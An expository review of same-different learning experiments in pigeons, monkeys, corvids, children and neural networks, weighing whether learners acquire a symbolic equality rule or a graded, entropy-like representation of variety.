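# Same-different learning in animals, infants and neural networks: symbolic rule or graded representation?

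## What is a same-different task, and what do the two accounts claim?

In a same-different task, a learner gives one response to identical items and another to items that differ. In a typical trial with a pigeon, a touchscreen displays two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. The pigeon gets food for pecking the lower picture if the two are identical, and for pecking the rectangle if they differ. With enough training, a pigeon chooses correctly on most trials, even with pictures it has never seen.

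Psychologists have run versions of the same-different task with honeybees, crows, baboons, chimpanzees, human infants and adults. Cognitive scientists have run it with neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple connected units whose connections change strength during training. William James wrote in 1890 that the sense of sameness is "the very keel and backbone of our thinking". Sameness is an odd thing to learn because no particular colour, shape or sound marks it. Two images can be the same, and so can two smells or two ideas. Researchers agree that many learners can do the task to some degree, but disagree about what those learners have acquired. The symbolic account claims that successful learners use a discrete representation of equality that applies to any item. The graded account claims that they use a continuous, noisy representation, and that how widely it applies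 depends on the training and the items.

Both sides can accept the same description of what there is to learn. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, write it as a function of two inputs:

same(x, y) = TRUE if x and y are identical in some respect, and FALSE otherwise.

The function is defined for any pair, such as two triangles or two tones, but training can include only a finite number of pairs. From eight pictures an experimenter can make 64 ordered pairs, 8 of them same and 56 different, and a learner could in principle memorise the right response to each. The phrase "in some respect" is also ambiguous, since two photographs of one apple show the same apple but are not the same image. Geiger and colleagues study only exact identity, and most of the animal experiments likewise use two copies of one picture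 for a same pair.

### The tasks, from easier to harder

David Premack, a psychologist who worked with chimpanzees, distinguished three tasks that all seem to test a grasp of sameness but differ greatly in difficulty: matching-to-sample, the two-item same-different task and relational matching (Gentner, Shao and colleagues, 2021, *Learning same and different relations*). Other researchers have since added tasks with displays of many items and tasks with patterns of repetition.

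In matching-to-sample, the learner sees one item, the sample, and then chooses between an identical item and a different one. If the sample is a square, the right choice is the square rather than, say, a triangle. Species from bees to apes learn this task and transfer it to new items. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks* that so many succeed because the learner can hold the sample in memory and then choose whatever it recognises. This procedure works for any sample, since any item can be held in memory, and it requires only ordinary recognition, without a representation of sameness.

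The two-item same-different task has no sample to remember and look for. The learner sees two items and has to classify the pair as same or different. Pigeons find this hard, but they can learn it. *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds* describes experiments with two primate and three bird species, including pigeons, in which the experimenters enlarged the training set step by step from 8 to 1,024 pictures. All five species eventually judged new pairs with high accuracy. Gentner and colleagues' claim that many species that can match fail this task, with pigeons as an example, is therefore too strong.

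Adding items makes the task easier. In a many-item display, the learner might see sixteen icons that are either all identical or all different. Pigeons and baboons that do badly with pairs often do well with these displays, probably because they respond to how varied the whole display is (its entropy) without relating the icons to one another.

Studies of infants often use repetition patterns. An infant hears a couple of minutes of syllable strings in the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and then hears strings of new syllables in either the same pattern or a different one. If the infant looks longer at the source of the unfamiliar pattern, that is a sign that it has noticed the change. Seven-month-olds looked longer in a well-known experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues. The infant makes no choice and earns no reward, so it is hard to compare the difficulty of this task with that of the others.

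Relational matching is the hardest of these tasks. The learner sees a pair and must choose another pair that has the same relation, so that AA goes with BB and CD goes with EF. The two pairs share no items, so recognising an item doesn't help. In the notation above, the learner must compute same(same(a, b), same(c, d)), which compares two comparisons. Kroupin and Carey (2021), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample (RMTS)*, report that children in schooled, industrialised populations succeed without training at about five. Gentner and colleagues report success at four, while Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues found that children succeed reliably only at six. Younger children and other animals often fail even when the experimenter corrects them, and some animals have kept failing for tens of thousands of trials.

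### Why new items are the basic test

Success on the training items is weak evidence that a learner has grasped the same-different relation. *Infants' Representations of Same and Different in Match- and Non-Match-to-Sample* (Hochmann, Mody and Carey, 2016) discusses a study in which ten-month-olds learned to look towards the card that matched a sample. Because the experimenters had used only two pairs of symbols, four separate habits, such as looking at the heart after a heart and at the star after a star, would have produced the same looking. Transfer is accuracy on items that never appeared in training. It rules out such habits because a learner cannot have formed a habit about an item it has never encountered.

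A transfer test can still mislead. If a new picture resembles an old one, the learner may treat it as the old one. If the experimenter repeats the new pictures and rewards correct answers with food, an animal may learn those answers within a few trials. A score between chance and training accuracy is also ambiguous. Suppose a pigeon scores 85% on its training pictures and 65% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The pigeon may be applying a perfect rule on 30% of the new trials and guessing on the rest, which would give 65%. Or it may be judging every new pair with the same weak, noisy sense of likeness. Some researchers therefore accept only full transfer, meaning equal accuracy on new and training items, as proof that an animal has the concept.

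### The symbolic account

In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (1998) noted that people easily extend a relation to cases they have never met. Someone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", will infer "frum", although neither word means anything. Marcus explained this by proposing that the mind works with symbols and variables, where a variable is a placeholder that any item can fill. He argued that the neural networks popular at the time could not learn to extend such relations beyond the range of their training.

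In a second example, from Marcus (2003), people again infer more than the evidence establishes. Marcus imagines people who study binary strings in which the output always copies the input and the last digit is always 0. Asked for the output that goes with 1111, they answer 1111. They infer that the output copies every input, even though no output they studied ended in 1 and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" would fit the examples just as well.

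A same-different rule of this type would read: for any x and y, if x = y, respond left; otherwise, respond right. The rule does not refer to any particular picture, so a learner who has it for eight pictures has it for all pictures. The main attraction of the account is that unlimited generalisation then needs no further explanation or training. The account belongs to a larger view, the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking consists of operations on mental symbols that combine somewhat as words do. That view still has active defenders, including Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum in *The Best Game in Town*.

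Premack, who worked with chimpanzees, reached a related position but required stronger evidence. In *The codes of man and beasts*, Premack (1983) argued that an animal can represent the places of things in an imaginal code, made of mental images, but needs a more abstract code to judge relations between relations. He held that language training cannot create the abstract code, though it may help a species that already has it. A later essay, *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy*, gives the reasoning. An observer can check that two oranges are alike by mentally laying one over the other, but laying a pair of oranges over a pair of keys doesn't show that both are "same" pairs. One solution is to label each pair "same" or "different" and compare the labels. Chimpanzees that had learned plastic tokens for the two words then matched relations on the first problem.

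In Premack's view, a pigeon that pecks correctly at new pairs of pictures has not shown a concept of sameness. He describes inferring the concept from this behavior as an error that reduces sameness to physical similarity. He accepts only relational matching as evidence of the concept. Critics of the symbolic account sometimes wrongly attribute to him the broader claim that success in any equality task is evidence of symbols.

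### The graded account

Supporters of the graded account draw on the same experiments but focus on how the animals learned. Wasserman, Castro and Fagot (2017) take this view in *Relational Thinking in Animals and Humans*, and Geiger and colleagues summarise and adopt it. They accept that pigeons, crows and baboons generalise to new items, but they don't find the pattern they would expect of an all-or-none symbol. Learning takes hundreds to tens of thousands of trials, the level of transfer depends heavily on how varied the training items were, and errors persist in the final performance. Experimenters can manipulate the variety of training directly. In *Object-specific and relational learning in pigeons*, Castro, Wasserman and colleagues gradually increased the number of different displays in the training set.

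In a small model of this idea, d(x, y) is the learner's internal measure of how much two items differ, and e is random noise that changes from trial to trial. The learner responds "same" whenever d(x, y) + e falls below a threshold c. Training adjusts how much each feature of the items contributes to d. If the training pictures differed only in colour, shape contributes little, and the learner will often respond "same" to two new pictures that differ only in shape. As the training set becomes more varied, more features contribute to d and transfer improves gradually. Some errors remain because the noise never disappears.

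Carstensen and Frank (2021), in *Do graded representations support abstract thought?*, propose graded representations as a way to reconcile the surprising successes and puzzling failures found in studies of both animals and children. Bees that match colours and preschoolers who cannot match pairs are hard to explain together if a learner either has the concept or lacks it. A graded representation, however, can be good enough for one task and too weak for a harder one. Geiger and colleagues add that neural networks learn slowly and imperfectly, and that their learning depends on the variety of examples. They trained networks with no built-in symbols to judge equality on entirely new items.

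### The circularity argument

Geiger and colleagues also argue against the symbolic account without relying on their networks. If success in an equality task implies a symbol for equality in the mind, then newborns and bees must have that symbol. Newborns are sensitive to repetition, and areas of their left temporal and frontal cortex respond to syllable strings such as "mu ba ba" but not to "mu ba ge". Bees learn to match and apply what they learned to new items. But if nearly every creature has the symbol, it cannot explain why one species learns a task in a few dozen trials and another needs thousands, or why a child who notices repetitions in infancy fails relational matching at three.

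The symbolic account faces two objections, of which the second is stronger. The first is that the account is circular, because success is the only evidence for the symbol and the symbol is then used to explain the success. A defender can avoid this by not counting every success as evidence. Premack counted only relational matching, and Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues hold that matching-to-sample needs no symbol for "same", so bees' success at it would not show that they have one. The second objection is that, even if bees do have symbols, the symbol alone does not explain why equality tasks differ so much in difficulty.

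### The symbolic reply

Defenders of the rule account usually reply that a learner can have a discrete rule and still make errors. It can misperceive the items, forget the first while looking at the second, fail to suppress an old habit, or not care enough about the reward. A pigeon that has a perfect rule but guesses on 40% of trials will score about 80%. On this view, graded scores mostly reflect these other factors and are weak evidence about the rule itself.

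Human adults provide good evidence that this can happen. Hochmann, Mody and Carey told adults to indicate whichever of two cards differed from a third. On the hardest trials, where the different card was visible and the other was hidden, the adults were right only 79% of the time, even though they knew the words "same" and "different" and had heard the rule from the experimenter. When told to indicate the matching card, adults scored 98% overall. In another experiment, which Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues describe, 52% of adults who had to discover a same-different rule from two-item displays failed to reach the criterion within 48 trials, but nobody concludes from this that half of all adults lack the concept.

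Kroupin and Carey list several things that a learner who fails relational matching might lack: the capacity to represent the relation, enough working memory or inhibitory control, the experience needed to form the representation, or just the expectation that relations matter, which they call an inductive bias. They think each explanation is right for some populations. To isolate the bias, they gave four-year-olds, who normally perform at chance on relational matching, eight trials of matching cards by the number or size of the items on them. The children then scored above chance on relational matching, with no feedback during the test. Eight trials of matching identical cards had no such effect. Since the training contained no relational matches, it can hardly have taught the children what sameness is. They must already have had some representation of it and not thought to use it.

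That result weakens the case that failing the task means lacking the relevant representation. It is less helpful in deciding whether the representation is symbolic, because the one the children had been ignoring could be graded. If the rule's defenders can attribute any score to noise, no score can count against the rule, so they need to say in advance what the noise should look like. Simple guessing, for instance, should lower accuracy on old and new items equally. A gap between old and new items needs another explanation, such as new pictures being harder to perceive, which an experimenter can check separately.

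### Abstract, discrete and sudden

Part of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the learner's representation is abstract, whether it is discrete, and whether the learner acquired it suddenly. A textbook symbolic rule would have all three properties, so researchers may take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

A representation is abstract to the extent that it applies to items that have nothing in common with the training items, and researchers test this by looking for transfer. The matching procedure described earlier, in which the learner holds any sample in memory and looks for it again, is abstract in this sense even though it includes no symbol for sameness. Abstractness can also be partial. Gentner and colleagues, who believe that people build up relations by comparing examples and then stabilise them with words, think infants' early versions are probably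 more concrete and more tied to context than adults' versions.

A discrete representation of equality has two values, yes and no, while a continuous one varies with how different the items are. In a worked example by Geiger and colleagues, each item is a pair of numbers and a very small network computes |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|. The sum is zero exactly when the items are identical, whatever the numbers are, so the computation is fully abstract and covers every possible item in that format. But it is not discrete, because the sum grows smoothly as the items move apart. A pigeon that had memorised 64 pairs, each with a definite answer, would have a discrete representation that is not abstract. Full transfer is therefore compatible with a continuous representation, and the transfer test by itself cannot show whether an animal has a symbol. Geiger and colleagues concede that a defender of symbols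 could say that networks like theirs have learned symbols, in that some internal states play the causal role of a variable. They regard that dispute as increasingly one about terminology.

Suddenness concerns how a representation developed over time. Long training does not show that it developed gradually. Kroupin and Carey point out that an animal that succeeds only after thousands of trials may have built a new representation, or may have had the representation from the start and only slowly come to favour it over other ways of matching. A jump in accuracy also does not prove that the learner acquired a rule all at once. In the threshold model above, d can improve steadily for a long time while the learner still answers "same" to nearly every pair. Accuracy then climbs within a short stretch of trials once most of the differing pairs pass c.

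## Do pigeons respond to sameness or to how varied a display is?

Psychologists turned to many-item displays because pigeons had done badly with pairs. Young and Wasserman, in *Stimulus Control in Complex Visual Arrays*, describe an early experiment in which pigeons, after nearly 20,000 trials with pairs of slides, were over 80% correct on familiar pictures but only 62% correct on new ones. In 1995, Edward Wasserman of the University of Iowa and two colleagues tried displays of 16 icons that were either all identical or all different. After about 13,000 trials, their pigeons were 83% correct on the training icons and 71% correct on new ones.

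A second version worked even better. In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman randomly sorted 32 computer icons into two sets of 16. A "same" display had 16 copies of one icon, and a "different" display had one copy of each icon in the set, scattered over a 5 × 5 grid. Every icon appeared in both kinds of display, so no single icon revealed the answer. The pigeon pecked a green button for "same" and a red one for "different" (the colours were reversed for half the birds). It got food for a correct peck and had to repeat the trial after a wrong one. After 4,800 trials, four pigeons averaged 93% correct on the training set and 79% on the other 16 icons, which they had never seen.

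Young and Wasserman then showed the birds mixtures, which fall between the two training displays. The pigeons had not been trained on mixtures, and any choice earned food, so they could not learn a right answer during the test. One set of mixtures had 2 icons with 8 copies each, 4 icons with 4 copies each or 8 icons with 2 copies each. Another combined copies of one icon with icons that appeared once, from 14 copies plus 2 single icons to 2 copies plus 14 single icons. In both tests, the pigeons chose "different" more often as the display became more varied, with no abrupt switch.

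### Measuring variety in bits

To put all these displays on one scale, Young and Wasserman used entropy, a measure from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the display that one type of icon takes up, and the sum runs over all the types present. Three displays of 16 icons show how it works:

- With 16 identical icons there is one type, with p = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 bits.
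- With 16 different icons each type has p = 1/16, and log₂(1/16) = −4. Each type contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25, so the total is 4 bits.
- With 8 copies of one icon and 8 other icons that appear once, the repeated icon contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The single icons contribute 0.25 each, or 2 together, so the total is 2.5 bits.

The number of icon types is a simpler measure than entropy, and the two rise together in most of the mixtures. Young and Wasserman separated them by making displays that always had four types. The displays ranged from 13 copies of one icon and one each of three others, with an entropy of about 1 bit, to four copies of each icon, with an entropy of 2 bits. The pigeons still chose "different" more often for the more varied displays. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* compares several measures across three experiments, leaving out the two training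 displays. Entropy accounted for 85% of the variance in the pigeons' choices between display types. The number of types accounted for 70%, the average number of copies per type for 63%, and the number of copies of the most common icon for 60%.

### Two different icons look "same"

Entropy also explained a result that had baffled the experimenters. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues recount in *Concept Learning in Animals* that the Iowa group took pigeons that had mastered the 16-icon task and began training them with 12, 8, 4 and 2 icons. The birds kept answering "same" to two different icons, which earned them nothing, and within a day or two they stopped pecking on those trials.

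Two different icons have p = 1/2 each, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. A pigeon that has learned one response for 0 bits and another for 4 bits should therefore treat two different icons as a same display, since 1 is closer to 0 than to 4. Any number of identical icons has an entropy of 0, so same displays should be unaffected by size. Young, Wasserman and Garner, in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, tested this by training pigeons on 16 icons and then showing them smaller displays, again with food for either choice. Zentall and colleagues report the accuracies, which average over same and different displays:

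| Icons in display | Entropy when all differ (bits) | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 54% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 73% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 79% |
| 14 | 3.8 | 83% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 89% |

The pigeons averaged 49% with two icons because they usually answered "same", not because they were guessing. Accuracy on same displays did not change with the number of icons, so all the loss came from different displays. If the birds were right on about 90% of same displays, for example, an average of 49% means that they answered "different" to two different icons less than a tenth of the time. Unfamiliarity with small displays does not fully explain the loss. In a second experiment, Young and colleagues included displays of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 icons from the start of training, and the pigeons still did better with more icons.

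### From a smooth curve to a graded representation

A pigeon with the rule "answer 'same' only if all the icons are identical" should choose "different" for every mixture, while a pigeon with the rule "answer 'different' only if no icon repeats" should choose "same" for every mixture. Under either rule, responses would switch abruptly, but the pigeons' responses changed gradually with the variety of the display. The threshold model in the previous section would produce this gradual change if the learner's internal measure were the variety of the whole display, with noise added on each trial. Baboons trained on the same displays also gave graded responses.

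The slope alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because an all-or-none rule could also produce a smooth curve. Suppose a pigeon looks at just two icons, picked at random, and applies such a rule perfectly. In a display of 2 icons with 8 copies each, the two it picks will differ 53% of the time. With 4 icons the figure is 80%, and with 8 icons it is 93%. But this pigeon would also be right every time on displays of just two different icons, where real pigeons do worst. The rule could still fit if the pigeon made many comparisons and answered "different" only after enough mismatches, but its choice would then depend on a count of mismatches, which is a graded quantity. The small displays are therefore better evidence for the graded account than the mixtures are.

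Further support comes from evidence that pigeons judge variety much as people and animals judge weight and brightness. Castro and Wasserman, in *The dimensional nature of same-different discrimination behavior in pigeons*, found that pigeons became faster and more accurate as the gap in entropy between arrays widened. For a gap of a given size, the birds did better when both entropies were low. This pattern follows Weber's law, which is typical of continuous magnitudes. For example, one more candle is easier to notice beside two candles than beside fifty. Young and Wasserman, in *The pigeon's discrimination of visual entropy*, reached the same conclusion using a different procedure, in which some pigeons got food for responding to the more varied arrays and others for responding to the less varied ones. The birds rewarded for choosing high variety did better, as expected if their scale for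 variety is logarithmic rather than linear.

Young and Wasserman, in *Detecting variety*, asked whether complete uniformity is special. People found it much easier to tell displays of identical items from displays with any variety than to tell displays of completely different items from displays with some repetition. Pigeons showed the same advantage, though a smaller one. This finding could fit either account, because uniformity would be special under a rule about identity and also under a logarithmic scale of variety, which stretches out differences at the low end.

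Recent reviews disagree about what such results mean. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) describes the pigeons' response to mixtures as graded and psychophysical, meaning that it resembles judging a physical magnitude. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) argues that birds must solve same-different tasks by a rule, since two same pairs may have no visible feature in common. The 16-icon displays are a counterexample to that inference, because two displays with no icon in common can have the same entropy.

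### What entropy leaves out

Calculating p in the entropy formula requires classifying any two icons as either the same type or different types. A pigeon that responded only to entropy might therefore be making all-or-none identity judgements and then adding them up. To test whether the comparison itself is graded, an experimenter has to vary how much the icons differ while holding entropy constant.

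The Iowa researchers tested pigeons with items that could differ in brightness, size, orientation and shape. All the "different" displays had an entropy of 3 bits, but the pigeons were more likely to answer "same" when the items were more alike, especially when they had the same brightness. Pigeons also chose "same" slightly more often when the identical icons in a mixture sat close together than when they were spread out, although spacing doesn't change entropy either.

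To explain these effects, the researchers built a model that they named finding differences. It borrows an idea from theories of visual search, that an item stands out to the extent that it differs from its neighbours. The difference between items x and y is

d(x, y) = Σ sᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of the items on feature i, such as brightness, and sᵢ is the weight of that feature for the observer. Each item then gets an activation, which is the sum of its differences from all the other items after multiplying each difference by e^(−c × distance). The average activation over the display determines, through an S-shaped curve, how likely the observer is to choose "different". For pigeons the best value of c was 0.65. At that value a difference from an adjacent item counts for about half its full size, and a difference from an item three cells away for about a seventh.

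This model gives two different icons a low score because each has only one neighbour to differ from, so it reproduces the pigeons' "same" responses without calculating entropy. It fitted the older experiments about as well as a version of entropy that the researchers had adjusted for position, and, unlike entropy, it can also handle degrees of similarity. This model is more useful to the graded account because it compares two items on a continuous scale.

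Castro, Wasserman and Young (2012) tested the role of entropy directly in *Variations on variability*. If only entropy matters, pigeons should respond the same way whether an experimenter lowers it by repeating icons or by removing them. A display with eight copies each of two icons, for instance, has the same entropy as a display with one copy of each. Entropy explained a large part of the pigeons' choices, but not all of them.

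Entropy explained pigeons' choices less well when the icons appeared one after another. In Young and Wasserman, *Successive Same-Different Discrimination*, four pigeons learned to classify lists of 16 icons with 92% accuracy, but scored only 57% with new icons. After training on a second set of icons, they scored 73% with a third. Icons near the end of a list had more influence than earlier ones, which suggests that the birds had forgotten some of the list. The results with short lists were harder to explain by entropy. A list of identical icons has zero entropy at any length, so the pigeons should have kept answering "same" as lists got shorter, but their accuracy fell towards chance on both same and different lists. Young and Wasserman concluded that the birds also need to accumulate enough evidence before they can choose with any confidence. Entropy alone accounted for 68% of the variance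 in this task, and adding memory and evidence accumulation to the model raised this to 89%.

### Finding the odd one out

Cook, Katz and Cavoto used displays that resemble a visual search. On "different" trials, one item appeared among copies of another, and on "same" trials, all the items matched. Their pigeons were 81.5% correct with six locations, 78.3% with four and 74.7% with three.

As in the Iowa experiments, the pigeons did worse with fewer items, but here entropy rose as the displays shrank. A display with one odd item has an entropy of 0.65 bits when there are six items in total, 0.81 when there are four and 0.92 when there are three. If the pigeons had been responding to entropy, they should have done better with smaller displays. They were probably noticing the odd item, which is less conspicuous when fewer identical items surround it.

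Gibson, Wasserman and Cook (2006), in *Not all same-different discriminations are created equal*, trained the same four pigeons on both kinds of task. The birds quickly learned to tell 16 identical icons from 16 different ones, but failed to tell 16 identical icons from a display of 15 identical icons and one odd one, which has an entropy of only 0.34 bits. They learned this second task once they were required to find the odd icon and peck it, while their performance with 16 different icons hardly changed. In both tasks, they transferred what they had learned to new icons.

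Gibson and colleagues conclude that a single entropy scale cannot explain both abilities. The unchanged performance alone doesn't show this, because a bird could in principle lower its threshold to just above zero, and a display of 16 different icons would still be far above it. It is harder to explain with one scale why pecking the odd icon helped so much, since pecking didn't change how varied the display was. The pigeons seem to have at least two ways of doing same-different tasks. That counts against entropy as a complete theory, but it doesn't favour the symbolic account, because a bird can notice an item that stands out from its neighbours without a symbol for equality.

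### Particular icons and the relation between them

In the experiments so far, particular icons did not predict the correct answer. Outside the laboratory, an animal can often use both the individual items and the relation between them. Gibson and Wasserman, in *Pigeons learn stimulus identity and stimulus relations*, gave pigeons displays in which both cues predicted the answer, and the pigeons learned both. When the cues conflicted, the icons influenced the pigeons' choices more than the relation did.

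Pigeons have excellent memories for pictures, so they might memorise the icons first and learn the relation later. Gibson and Wasserman checked this by training seven new pigeons and testing them throughout training. For some birds, all same displays used icons from set A and all different displays used icons from set B. For the others, the sets were reversed. Displays of new icons from set C tested the relation alone. Other test displays swapped sets A and B, so that the icons and the relation pointed to opposite answers and a bird relying on the icons would score below 50%.

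The icons and the relation began to control the pigeons' choices at about the same time. In the third block of four sessions, the birds rose above chance on set C and fell below chance on the exchanged displays. Control by both cues then increased, rather than shifting from the icons to the relation. It increased more for the icons, which had the stronger influence in most later blocks. The pigeons needed an average of 1,952 trials to reach 85% correct, compared with about 4,450 in the earlier experiment, where only the relation was useful.

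Pigeons do not need to recognise the items, though. In *Same/different discrimination learning with trial-unique stimuli*, Brooks and Wasserman used mosaics that never appeared on more than one trial. The birds still learned the task, apparently by comparing the mosaics' spatial layout, and college students responded similarly.

### The objection from two-item displays

Katz and Wright, who ran the two-item experiments with growing sets of pictures, object that many-item displays do not measure a same-different concept. They argue that an animal that can judge whether objects differ should find two objects the simplest case. If it succeeds with 16 icons but calls two different icons "same", it must have learned to respond to something else, such as how varied or uneven the display looks. They consider the two-item task the real test because a pair offers fewer such overall patterns to exploit.

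The objection is right about what the array-trained birds had learned. Calling two different icons "same" is too basic an error for a bird that is applying a concept of sameness. The array experiments therefore show that pigeons judge variety on a graded scale, but they don't show whether pigeons trained on pairs also do this.

Wasserman and his colleagues reasonably reply that a pair also has an entropy. To tell two identical pictures from two different ones, a pigeon must distinguish 0 bits from 1, whereas in the 16-icon task it must distinguish 0 from 4. On this view pairs are a harder version of the same task, which would explain why pigeons learn them so slowly. But the idea is almost impossible to test with pairs alone, because every pair has either 0 bits or 1. An experimenter would have to vary how similar the two pictures are.

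### How people respond to the same displays

Most people respond more categorically than the pigeons did. Zentall and colleagues describe an experiment in which college students learned by trial and error which of two keys went with each display. The experimenters never used the words "same" or "different". After training with 16 icons, the students saw mixtures and smaller displays. About 80% responded categorically. They chose "different" for nearly every mixture, and the number of icons had little effect on their choices. The other 20% responded continuously. Their answers shifted gradually with the mixture, and they were more likely to call different icons "same" when there were fewer of them, as the pigeons were. Handedness, sex, age, grades and college test scores did not predict which group a student fell into.

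Zentall and colleagues offer two explanations. The categorical students may have put the displays into words, which would turn a matter of degree into a choice between two labels. Or everyone may perceive entropy on the same continuous scale and differ only in where they set the threshold for "different". A student with a threshold just above 0 bits would call any display with a single odd icon "different" and so appear to follow a rule, while a student or pigeon with a threshold near the middle would show a gradual change. On the second explanation, the sharp step in the human data is compatible with a graded representation.

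Training can bring out the gradual pattern in people. In another experiment from the Iowa group, students learned to separate displays of 1 bit from displays of 3 bits, so checking whether all the icons were identical would not help. They then answered "different" on 14% of trials at 0.8 bits, 18% at 1.3 bits, 58% at 2.5 bits and 82% at 3.5 bits. Young and Wasserman, in *Entropy and Variability Discrimination*, also found that people can classify displays by entropy, though some relied on absolute entropy and others on relative entropy, which is a display's entropy divided by the highest possible for its number of icons. By the relative measure, two different icons are as varied as 16 different icons, so a person who judges variety this way could still avoid the pigeons' mistake.

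Castro, Young and Wasserman (2006), in *Effects of number of items and visual display variability on same-different discrimination*, suggest that judging variety may be the basis of same-different categorisation in general. Adults' difficulty with pairs gives this some support. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from Castro and Wasserman's (2013) *Humans deploy diverse strategies in learning same–different discrimination tasks*, 52% of adults failed to discover the rule from two-item displays. With 16-item displays only 21% failed, and those who learned did so sooner and responded faster.

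The training displays also affected what people learned. Training with 16 icons again produced categorical and continuous groups. Training with pairs produced a categorical group but no truly continuous one. Some people trained with pairs called any larger display "same" if it contained at least two identical icons. This rule had worked in training because, in a pair, "all the icons match" and "at least two icons match" are the same condition.

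## Does transfer grow with the number of training items?

Katz and Wright used pairs of pictures to test how much variety an animal needs in training before it can judge new pictures. They started with eight pictures and used the touchscreen task from the first section, in which the animal picks the lower picture for "same" and a white rectangle for "different". A pigeon had to peck the upper picture 20 times before the lower picture and the rectangle appeared, and a rhesus monkey had to touch it ten times. Capuchin monkeys saw both pictures at once and only had to choose. Each session had 50 same and 50 different trials.

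Once an animal had mastered the eight pictures, it took a transfer test of six sessions, each with 90 familiar trials and 10 trials with new pictures. Each new picture appeared on only one trial. Katz and Wright then doubled the training set to 16 pictures and retrained the animal. They kept doubling and retraining, up to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons, and repeated the transfer test at every size except 16. The set-size function is accuracy on new pictures plotted against the number of training pictures.

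### Monkeys, pigeons and corvids

*Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) reports that monkeys and pigeons took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first eight pictures. They then scored at chance (50%) on new pictures. Transfer rose as the training set grew, until it equalled the training accuracy of 80–85%. Both monkey species reached this level with 128 pictures, and the pigeons with 256.

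By then the animals had also received much more training and taken several more tests, and either could have caused the improvement. Katz and Wright therefore kept some pigeons on the original eight pictures and gave them the same transfer tests at the same points in training. Another group stayed on eight pictures and took only one test, at the end. Neither group transferred. A single rhesus monkey that stayed on eight pictures improved on its second and third tests but fell back to chance on the fourth.

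A larger training set also makes it more likely that a new picture will resemble an old one. To test whether this explained the animals' transfer, Katz and Wright used people's ratings of how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures. The ratings had little or no correlation with transfer. The Wright Lab concludes that simple generalisation from familiar pictures cannot explain the results, but the ratings are good evidence for this only if pigeons and monkeys see roughly the same similarities that people do.

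Another possibility is that a pigeon that has just pecked a picture 20 times might answer "same" whenever the lower picture looks familiar. *Same/Different Concept Learning* (2006) reports that transfer remained full when trained pigeons no longer had to peck the upper picture, and when up to 30 seconds passed between the two pictures. With the delay, the two pictures were never on the screen together, so it is also hard to explain the pigeons' success by the overall look of the display. Familiarity still had some influence. *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds* reports that animals made more errors in the delayed task when the second picture had appeared on an earlier trial. For pigeons this effect was larger after 10 seconds than after 1 second, while for rhesus monkeys the delay made little difference.

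Wright, Kelly and their colleagues later gave the same task to two corvids, members of the crow family. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of pine seeds and recover them months later, so the researchers expected them to be good at relations. After training with eight pictures, the nutcrackers scored 66% on new ones. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that their transfer rose linearly with the logarithm of the set size and matched their training accuracy at 128 pictures. Each doubling of the set therefore added about the same amount, which was about 4 percentage points if their training accuracy was close to the 80–85% of the other species.

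*Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017) reports that black-billed magpies transferred partially after training with eight pictures and fully after 128. Magpies depend less on hidden food than nutcrackers do but did just as well, so memory for hidden seeds is unlikely to explain the nutcrackers' success.

### What a score of 70% could mean

Katz and Wright set three requirements for saying that an animal has learned the same-different concept. The test items must be new, must differ from the training items, and must never have been paired with them. Each should appear only once, or the experimenter must show that accuracy did not improve with repetition. Finally, the animal must show full transfer.

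They insist on full transfer because partial transfer is ambiguous, as the first section explained. In their example, a pigeon scores 90% on familiar pictures and 70% on new ones. Using a full rule on half the new trials and guessing on the rest would give that score:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

But a pigeon with a weak, noisy representation on every trial could get the same score. If the noise in the threshold model from the first section follows a normal distribution, and the threshold lies midway between the average same pair and the average different pair, a score of 90% requires those averages to be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise apart. A score of 70% requires a gap of about 1.0. So a pigeon that scores 90% on familiar pairs would score 70% on new ones if the gap for new pairs were about 40% as large.

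The nutcrackers' 66% is also ambiguous because it is an average over several birds. Every bird may have had a modest ability, or about half may have scored 82% while the others guessed. The group's accuracy can therefore rise smoothly with set size even if individual birds improve suddenly.

Blaisdell and Cook (2005) trained pigeons to choose between a same pair and a different pair, and found partial transfer. Katz and Wright object that the experimenters repeated the test items, that some of the test colours may not have been new to the birds, and that choosing between two pairs is easier than judging one. In signal detection theory, seeing both pairs multiplies the effective separation between same and different by √2, so a bird that is right 70% of the time with single pairs would be right about 77% of the time when choosing between two.

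Full transfer is a sensible standard for deciding whether a species can apply what it has learned to anything new, but it is less useful for deciding between the symbolic and graded accounts, because both can explain it. The accounts differ more in how they explain partial transfer. If the pigeon is guessing on half the trials, it should miss obvious differences between new pictures as often as subtle ones, whereas if it has a weak representation, most of its errors should be on the subtle ones.

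### Gradual abstraction or less memorising?

On the graded reading, each new training picture makes the animal's comparison a little more general, so transfer rises continuously as pictures are added. On the other reading, animals memorise the answers when the training set is small and start using the same-different relation when there are too many pictures to memorise. This switch could be sudden, or it could be gradual if the animal uses the relation on more and more trials.

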